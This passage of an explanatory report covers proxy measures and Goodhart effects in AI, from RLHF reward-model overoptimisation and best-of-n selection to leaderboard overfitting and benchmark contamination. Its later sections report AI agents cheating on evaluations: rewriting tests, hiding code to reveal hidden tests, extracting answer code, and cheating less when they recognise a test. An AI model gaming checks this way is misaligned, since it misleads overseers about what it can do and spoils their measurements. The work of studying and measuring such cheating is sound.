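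The clearest harm was to reviewing, which did not count towards the target. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month, so reviewers spread roughly the same attention over far more code and approved much of it without comment. Unlike the technician in the boiler example, they had not abandoned care. AI would probably have caused some of this even without a target.

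The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But the reversal rate would not show whether code that works today will be hard to maintain in three years. The code also became more expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per programmer, while pull requests per programmer rose by about 70 per cent.

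### More code, but not much more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The gain they found depended heavily on what they counted.

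| Measure | Output with AI, compared with output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

A manager who judged AI by lines of code would conclude that it had transformed the company, while one who counted releases would see a useful but moderate improvement. The figures combine three generations of tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the newest tools, which work without supervision, add nothing to the last row because they cannot release software directly.

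Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks, since people still have to review, test and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. If both had equal weight in a standard production function with this elasticity, doubling the code would raise final output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

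A proxy can become less accurate even when nobody games it. Lines of code used to be a rough guide to how much software a person produced because writing them took time. Once AI made them quick to write, they became a much worse guide, even for programmers whose employers had never counted them. A company that now rewards lines of code would also give programmers a reason to pad their code, making the proxy worse still.

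Releases are a proxy too, because software is useful only if somebody uses it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large online marketplaces but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study covers little of the software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, so we can't tell from it whether the extra pull requests in He and colleagues' study were worthwhile.

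### Judgement and unwritten rules

Companies do not have to turn every goal into a number. A manager can look at all of an employee's work and set a year-end bonus, perhaps using deliberately vague criteria. No court could enforce a promise to reward "good work", but the company may keep it to preserve the employee's trust. Economists call this kind of arrangement a relational contract.

Suppose an employee who trusts the promise is worth £2,000 a year more to the company, after the bonus, than one who doesn't. If there is an 80 per cent chance each year that the relationship continues, the expected future gain from trust is

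£2,000 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = £8,000.

The company would lose more than it saved by breaking a promise to pay £5,000, but it would be tempted to break a promise to pay £10,000. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that the employment will continue, the expected gain from keeping the promise is £2,000, so relying on a manager's judgement works less well where people change jobs often. The manager's opinion is also a proxy, and employees can try to impress the manager instead of doing good work.

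Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield connect these arrangements to the theory of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible situation. People almost never write one, because they cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some facts. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Courts and customs fill such gaps with implied terms.

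The paper argues that the reward given to an AI system is incomplete for similar reasons, and that this is routine rather than an occasional mistake by careless engineers. In its main example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over, because the reward does not mention vases. A person paid only to move boxes would walk around the vase, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed, even without a written rule about vases.

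A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, most people would not care about the vase, unless perhaps it was sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want a robot to learn to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and to count that condemnation against those actions, rather than follow a fixed list of values.

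This describes well how many employees behave when their instructions don't cover a situation, but it has two weaknesses as a remedy. First, unwritten rules can support a bad target. In a bank branch where everyone opens fake accounts, a new employee who learns the local norms will learn to open them too. Second, predicted condemnation is another proxy, so a robot that minimised it might break the vase and hide the pieces instead of leaving the vase alone.

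## What happens when machine-learning systems optimise a reward?

A robot that tried to avoid condemnation would need to predict it, and developers of language models already train on similar predictions. They can't write down a formula for a helpful answer, so they train one model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train another to write answers that the first one rates highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

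To begin, a language model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. After thousands of such comparisons, the developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They usually assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)),

and look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88 per cent. The language model then writes many more answers, and the developers adjust it in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Helpfulness is the goal, and the reward model's score is the proxy.

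Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to use the same score. The language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The language model doesn't change. OpenAI found that even best-of-4 significantly improved WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. Best-of-64 beat the version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because it could visit many more websites.

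Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far either method has moved the system from where it started. This is the average, over the answers the new system gives, of

log(new probability / original probability).

If a system gives only answers from a group that made up 1% of the original system's answers, and keeps their relative proportions, its KL divergence from the original is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows so slowly that doubling the candidates from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only about 0.7.

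### A model in place of human judges

Developers had often noticed that too much optimisation against a reward model made answers worse, but measuring this would have required a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers kept a tenth of these pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model, tracking both the smaller model's score and the gold score.

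The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's average gold score is zero, the gold score after best-of-n selection is approximately

d(α − βd),

and after reinforcement learning it is approximately

d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, α is the gold score's initial rate of increase, and β determines how soon the score starts to fall. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25.

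| Answers per question (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers, and the decline is slow. With these constants, the gold score would return to zero only after about 24 million answers per question.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement-learning formula is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails near the starting point.

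Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or damage, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare them. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

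Larger reward models trained on the same data led to higher gold scores, and β shrank smoothly as the reward models grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Making the language model larger had less effect on over-optimisation, though only two sizes were tested. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

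Gao and colleagues also related the curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise cannot explain the peak, because the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, but it can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy from the start. They attribute the later decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any in that data.

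They did not test this explanation separately from its rivals. They acknowledged that noise with a different distribution could also produce a peak, as power-law errors did in the hiring example. Causal Goodhart would occur if informative answers tended to be long and the reward model rewarded length instead of information. In their data, it would look much like the regressional kind. They expected no adversarial Goodhart because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that their curves might break down once models could do so.

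### Is this overfitting?

Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. Sampling error causes some over-optimisation, but not all of it. When they trained a reward model four times over on the same comparisons, the gold score did not change, whereas using four times as many fresh comparisons improved it substantially.

Other results do not match the usual pattern of overfitting. The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one, so the labels contained no random errors like those that distorted the most flexible curve in the spring example. The larger reward models also did better. The smaller ones may have been unable to represent how the gold model judged answers, which would be closer to underfitting.

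A reward model can also do well on held-out comparisons and still fail later, because optimisation changes the answers it has to judge. Suppose the original model gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 60,000 attempts. A test set of 90,000 comparisons has 180,000 answers if none is repeated, and about three will be of this kind, too few to affect the reward model's test results much. But a best-of-60,000 search, which generates 60,000 answers and returns the one the reward model rates highest, has a 63 per cent chance of generating at least one. If the reward model rates such answers above all others, the search will then return one.

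More comparisons of the same kind would eventually correct this error, but it would be much quicker to label the answers that the optimised system now gives. Gao and colleagues calculate what this might achieve if developers divide the training into k rounds and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and each round covers a distance of d/k, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

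The extra term, βd log k, is the benefit of the fresh labels. They did not run this experiment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports later work in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation, but with smaller gains each time.

A gap between training and test results can look like overfitting but have another cause. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied models trained on maths problems in which a disguised problem number gave away the answer. Training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated. To identify the answers that depended on the leak, they replaced the number with a wrong one and checked whether the model still answered correctly. The model had learned a pattern that held throughout the training data rather than fitting random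 errors, so more problems with the same leak would not have helped.

### What the labels leave out

The experiments with a gold model used labels that were correct by definition, but human labels can be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand whose human judges rewarded it for appearing to grasp a ball when it had not. More judgements from people watching from the same angle would have repeated the mistake. The curves in Gao and colleagues' paper measure only how far a reward model departs from its labels. Human labels can also depart from what people want, so total over-optimisation in practice could be worse than those curves show.

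The omission is easiest to see when developers write the reward themselves. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, but did not depend on whether the answer was right. The reward rose steadily during training, while accuracy fell from 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 7 per cent, because the share of responses with an answer in the required form dropped from 90 to 11 per cent.

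The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or it may have run out of room. Responses had a limit of 256 tokens and the answer had to come last, so a model that padded its response would hit the limit before reaching the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say that they cannot yet tell these explanations apart, but that a test with a higher limit would. Either way, no amount of extra training on this reward would have taught the model that answers matter.

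The size of the damage also depends on how one measures the goal. Sahoo and Shenk tracked a second score that gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Their results imply that this score fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because a model that guesses and a model that gives no answer both score about zero.

### Other shapes of curve

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the intended task. It can happen without any training. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, can pick answers that the model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case mathematically. Its abstract calls a rise and then a fall in true quality "inevitable" for best-of-n and similar methods, but the paper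 itself allows quality to rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise as n grows.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a small example to show how the outcome depends on where the reward model makes its mistakes. In the example, a language model can give only five answers, and two reward models score them differently.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True value | Score from A | Score from B |
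|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Reward model A overrates two rare answers, while B overrates the most common one. Best-of-n selection then gives these average true values.

| Answers per question (n) | Selecting with A | Selecting with B |
|---|---|---|
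| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With A, a small search usually finds the good answer c, but a large one nearly always finds the overrated answer e. With B, the overrated answer is so common that even choosing between two answers does harm. Wahi also points out that an error can be harmless. If a reward model adds 10 points to every score, the ranking stays the same, so best-of-n selects the same answers.

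Khalaf and colleagues go on to claim that the curve has at most one turning point for any true reward that is bounded and never negative. This seems to need a further condition. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles, or between the 99.9th and 99.999th, and is worthless otherwise. The chance that best-of-n picks a good answer is then

0.9^n − 0.5^n + 0.99999^n − 0.999^n.

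This is 40 per cent for one answer, 61 per cent for three, 5 per cent for 50, 94 per cent for 5,000 and almost zero for a million. The claim does hold if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it. This pattern may be common, but a developer who sees quality fall cannot be sure from the theorem alone that it will keep falling.

### How small errors become common ones

In their survey, Wang and colleagues propose a general explanation for these failures, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A single score compresses everything people care about, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, can receive the same score. Optimisation then amplifies the resulting errors by moving the model towards whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. Over repeated rounds, the model and its evaluator may also adapt to each other and develop the same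 blind spots.

Compression produces a misspecified proxy, and amplification is the effect of optimisation pressure. Mutual adaptation is a kind of behavioural response, but by a model in training rather than a bank or an employee. The survey sorts reward hacking by what the model exploits. At the simplest level, the model writes longer answers or agrees with the user, because human judges tend to reward both. It may also invent reasoning to support an answer, exploit the biases of an AI judge, or tamper with the tests.

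The account is useful for organising examples, but the survey overstates it by calling an eventual decline in quality a "structural guarantee". Wahi notes that a single number can preserve the whole ranking a task requires. Compression does harm only if it discards something that matters and the optimiser can exploit the omission.

Wahi extends the account to systems that improve by rewriting their own instructions. In one production system, an AI judge checked whether another model's explanations matched the expected reasoning. A change to the instructions made the model copy the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The model's precision at identifying defects, which was the actual task, did not improve. This is a single case from Wahi's own work, but it shows that a few lines of readable text can make a model repeat a reward hack in every later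 answer.

He also shows that a small change to a model can be more dangerous than a large one. Suppose a model gives three worthless answers equally often, and the proxy wrongly awards one point to the second. If training changes the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, the KL divergence is 0.280 and the average error falls from 0.33 to 0.15. If it changes them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, the KL divergence is only 0.013, but the error rises to 0.40.

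### Cheating by recent models

For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as running a program's tests. This removes the errors of a learned reward model, but a program can still pass the tests without doing the task. For example, an AI agent that can edit files may rewrite a test so that it always passes.

In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably measure the model's ability. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task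 Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026), depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of these figures as robust. Counting cheating as failure may make the estimate too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

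Gao and colleagues assumed that models are too weak for adversarial Goodhart, but this no longer holds for systems like the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by interest in how a test's scorer worked.

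Both cases happened during evaluations, so they do not show directly that training on rewards caused the behaviour. Such training is a plausible cause, because a model rewarded for using loopholes may keep looking for them. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* makes this connection when it describes an agent that used an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

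More recent tests show large differences between models. According to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and found reward-hacking rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time in Gray Swan's scenarios and 11 per cent in CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Its rate was about 30 per cent in a third test, which the forum writer peralice (2026) describes as still in progress in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*.

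A model may also cheat less when its prompt indicates that it is being tested. In one environment that tempts models to cheat, peralice found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts. When the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test.

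## Do held-out tests stay reliable once people aim at them?

Developers learn less from a test that a model can recognise, but using any test too often also makes it less reliable. The usual defence against overfitting is held-out data, such as the second set of readings from the spring. A model's first score on such data is a fair estimate of how it will do in future. If a developer then changes the model because of that score, the new model depends on the held-out data too.

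### How a test set leaks

Suppose a competition has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the organiser decided the answers by tossing a coin. Nobody can predict them, so every entry has a true accuracy of 50 per cent. Luck typically moves the score of a random list of answers by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. A contestant who submits 1,000 random lists and keeps the best one will score about 55 per cent.

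She can do much better by combining the lists. She keeps every list that scored above 50 per cent, which is about half of them, and answers each question as most of those lists do. On average the lists she keeps are right 51.3 per cent of the time, and a majority vote adds up these slight advantages. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe this attack. With k lists and n questions, her score is approximately

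Φ(0.56 × √(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For 1,000 questions this gives the following scores.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of the better lists | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% | 50% |

The cause is sampling error, so a larger test helps. With 100,000 questions, 1,000 lists would raise her score only to about 52 per cent. A developer can do a milder version of the same thing without intending to, by trying many small changes, keeping those that raise the test score and combining them.

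Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, splits its test data in two to guard against overfitting. During the competition, contestants see their scores on one part, the public leaderboard. The other part decides the prizes after the competition closes. This protects the final result, but the public leaderboard can still be misleading while the competition is running.

### Reporting less

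Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what contestants learn from each submission. If a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the margin is 1 point and the previous best is 80, the leaderboard shows 80 for a submission that scores 80.6 and 81 for one that scores 81.4.

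A contestant's reported score can therefore rise only about 100 times, however many lists she submits. The contestant with the random lists learns even less. In a run of 1,000 random scores, only seven or eight on average are new records, and fewer still beat the previous record by the required margin, so she has only a handful of lists to combine.

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log(k)/n)^(1/3), while their attack makes an ordinary leaderboard's error grow with √(k/n). Going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises the Ladder's bound by about a quarter but multiplies √k by about 32. They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log(k)/n). That limit is lower than the Ladder's bound, so a better method may exist.

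The margin is hard to choose in advance, so another version of the Ladder sets it automatically. A new submission must beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, this version produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's. The trial shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition, but not that it protects against overfitting, because there was hardly any in that competition.

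The guarantee also assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presented a new attack and a leaderboard algorithm that the attack damages less than it damages earlier ones.

Scientists exploring a dataset usually want more than the best score so far. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) designed a reusable holdout for them in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can consult the held-out data only through a program. For each question, the program compares the answers from the two datasets. If they are close, it returns the training answer, which the analyst already knew. If they are far apart, it returns the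 held-out answer with random noise added.

With a threshold of 4 points, the program returns 63 for a model that scores 63 per cent in training and 61 on the held-out data, but a number near 50 for one that scores 63 and 50. The analyst learns something new only when she has overfitted, so the program needs to limit only how often that happens. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the number of times she overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

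Dwork and colleagues tested this on random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. A simulated analyst kept the variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then built a model from the best 500. The model scored over 63 per cent on the held-out data, though its true accuracy was 50 per cent. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true figure. When 20 of the variables did carry some information about the label, the analyst could still find a good model using the reusable holdout.

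The experiment used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so the theorem does not guarantee its results, but they suggest that the method works outside the theorem's conditions. With a threshold of 4 points, an answer can be wrong by about 4 points even when the method works as intended, which is a large error in a field where developers compete over fractions of a point.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

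By the late 2010s, researchers had spent almost a decade competing on the best-known tests in machine learning: ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. They routinely adjusted their models to raise their scores on the same test images. If reusing test data is so dangerous, both tests should have been worthless by then.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They took the images from the original sources and gave the labellers the original instructions. They then ran old and new models on the new test sets.

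| Test | Model | Accuracy on the original images | Accuracy on the new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | One of the best in 2018 | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best in 2018 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | A basic ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | A method that predates deep networks | 85.6% | 73.1% |

Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. This looks like overfitting to the old images, but the pattern is wrong. Later models had gone through more rounds of adjustment, so they should have lost the most. Instead the order of the models hardly changed, and the better ones tended to lose less. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to

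1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so a gain of 10 points on the old images became a gain of about 11 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 it became nearly 17.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. The first is chance in drawing the new images, which accounts for only about 1 percentage point either way with 10,000 images. The second is the adaptivity gap, the part caused by reusing the old test. The third is the distribution gap, any part that arises because the new images are harder even for models that nobody had adjusted to the old test.

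Recht and colleagues had good evidence for a distribution gap. At least ten online workers had judged whether each candidate picture for ImageNet showed, say, a particular breed of dog. The researchers built three versions of the test that differed in how many workers had to agree.

| How they chose the pictures | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
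| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled pictures from the same website, yet the results differ by 14 points. It is still unclear why the new pictures in the top row were harder than the originals, since workers had agreed on 71 per cent of the original pictures on average, slightly less than on the new ones.

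*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in the matching. The votes of ten workers are a noisy measure of how clear a picture is. The original pictures had already passed one selection, while the new ones came from a pool with many unclear pictures. A new picture with seven votes out of ten was therefore more likely than an original with the same votes to have scored higher than its clarity deserved, like the applicants whose exam marks overstated their ability. After measuring agreement again and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could account for all but about 3.6 of the 11.7 points.

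So scores dropped mainly because the new test was harder than the original, though it was meant to be equally hard, and reuse probably did little damage. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, since this would not have changed the ranking.

Kaggle provides a cleaner test because it usually splits its data at random, so the public and private test sets come from the same distribution. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average difference was within 2 percentage points and about as likely to favour the public score as the private one.

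Five competitions had larger gaps, but these had other likely causes. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. The others had very little test data, such as 90 public examples, 100 private ones, or recordings from seven people. An accuracy of 80 per cent measured on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 points, so gaps of several points are normal. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

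Among the top tenth of submissions, public and private scores differed more often than expected by chance, which hints at overfitting. The differences were usually below 1 point, and overfitting was not large even in a competition with 35,000 submissions.

Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for why the damage was so small, but could not choose between them. Researchers may unintentionally behave like the Ladder, taking notice of a new model only when it clearly beats the previous best. Or the models may be so similar that picking the top scorer gains little from luck. A real developer submits only models that have first learned the training data well, unlike the contestant with random lists, who could submit any answers.

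Incentives may also matter on Kaggle. The private score decides the prizes, so a contestant wins nothing by overfitting the public leaderboard. But this cannot explain the ImageNet results, because researchers built their reputations on scores from the reused images.

Moritz Hardt, one of the Ladder's inventors, has since written a book about benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models (*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt, 2025). In an article with the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that benchmarks have produced reliable rankings but not reliable scores. Accuracy often changes a lot from one dataset to another, but the order of the models changes little. Researchers built a deliberately messy dataset called ImageNot, which resembles ImageNet only in size, and found the same order when they trained the main ImageNet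 models on it from scratch.

### When the answers are in the training data

Those models all learned from the same training images, so none had an advantage from its data. Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, which differ between companies. These collections may also contain the test itself, a problem developers call contamination.

Suppose model A can answer 60 per cent of new questions and model B can answer 65 per cent. If A has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of the test and B has seen none of it, A will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72 per cent, and B will score 65 per cent. Contamination has then reversed the models' ranking, the part of a benchmark's results that had stayed reliable through a decade of reuse.

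*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) collects evidence of contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, so they have a reason to want benchmarks discredited, but the studies they cite are by other people. In one, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and some commercial models could guess the hidden text, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no method of detecting contamination that is reliable in all circumstances. Landgrebe and Smith fairly conclude that developers can rarely rule contamination out, but they don't claim that every high score is false.

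Keeping a test off the web may not keep it secret, because testing a commercial model over the internet sends the questions to the model's owner. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) therefore proposes treating a test as leaked as soon as somebody puts it online or sends it to such a model. On that view a test can be used properly only once, which makes it hard for other researchers to repeat the result, a drawback the paper accepts.

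Hardt suggests instead that testers train every model on the same examples of the task before comparing them. This removes much of the advantage of a model that had already been trained more on the task. It may not help when a model has memorised the test answers, since training on similar questions will not teach those answers to the other models.

Rankings of language models have another weakness, unrelated to leaks. When a benchmark combines several tasks into one ranking, as many do, adding weak models can reverse the order of two stronger ones. Suppose A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. If we add up their places and the lower total wins, A wins with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 against B's 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Now two weak models enter. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A now has 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and B still has 5, so B wins although neither A nor B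 has changed.

### Choosing which model to submit

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. New questions arrive all the time, so nobody can memorise them in advance.

According to Landgrebe and Smith, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the best score. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions and luck gives each rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The best rating will be about 19 points too high on average, an advantage that a rival submitting only one model doesn't get.

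More votes would shrink that error, but they would not help if the versions differ in how well they please visitors. The winner may then have an accurate rating, perhaps because it writes longer or friendlier answers, and still be no better at anything else. Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed commercial models to visitors more often than open ones, which gave the commercial models' owners more data about what visitors ask and prefer. They describe the result as overfitting to the Arena. Part of it is statistical overfitting, but part comes from a misspecified proxy, since the votes of casual visitors measure only some of what makes a model useful.

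### Tests that fail correct answers

A test can also be wrong from the start. In SWE-bench, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and the software's own tests are run to check each fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 hand-checked problems, and companies often quoted their scores on it when they released a new model.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model repeatedly failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected working fixes.

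OpenAI deliberately examined the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It found 82 faulty problems, which means at least 16 per cent of the full 500 are faulty. If none of these could be solved from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84 per cent. Leading models were already near 80 per cent, so differences between their scores would then be weak evidence of which one writes better software.

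OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. This contamination makes the faulty tests worse, because a test that accepts only the original programmer's fix will pass a model that remembers it and fail one that works out a different fix.

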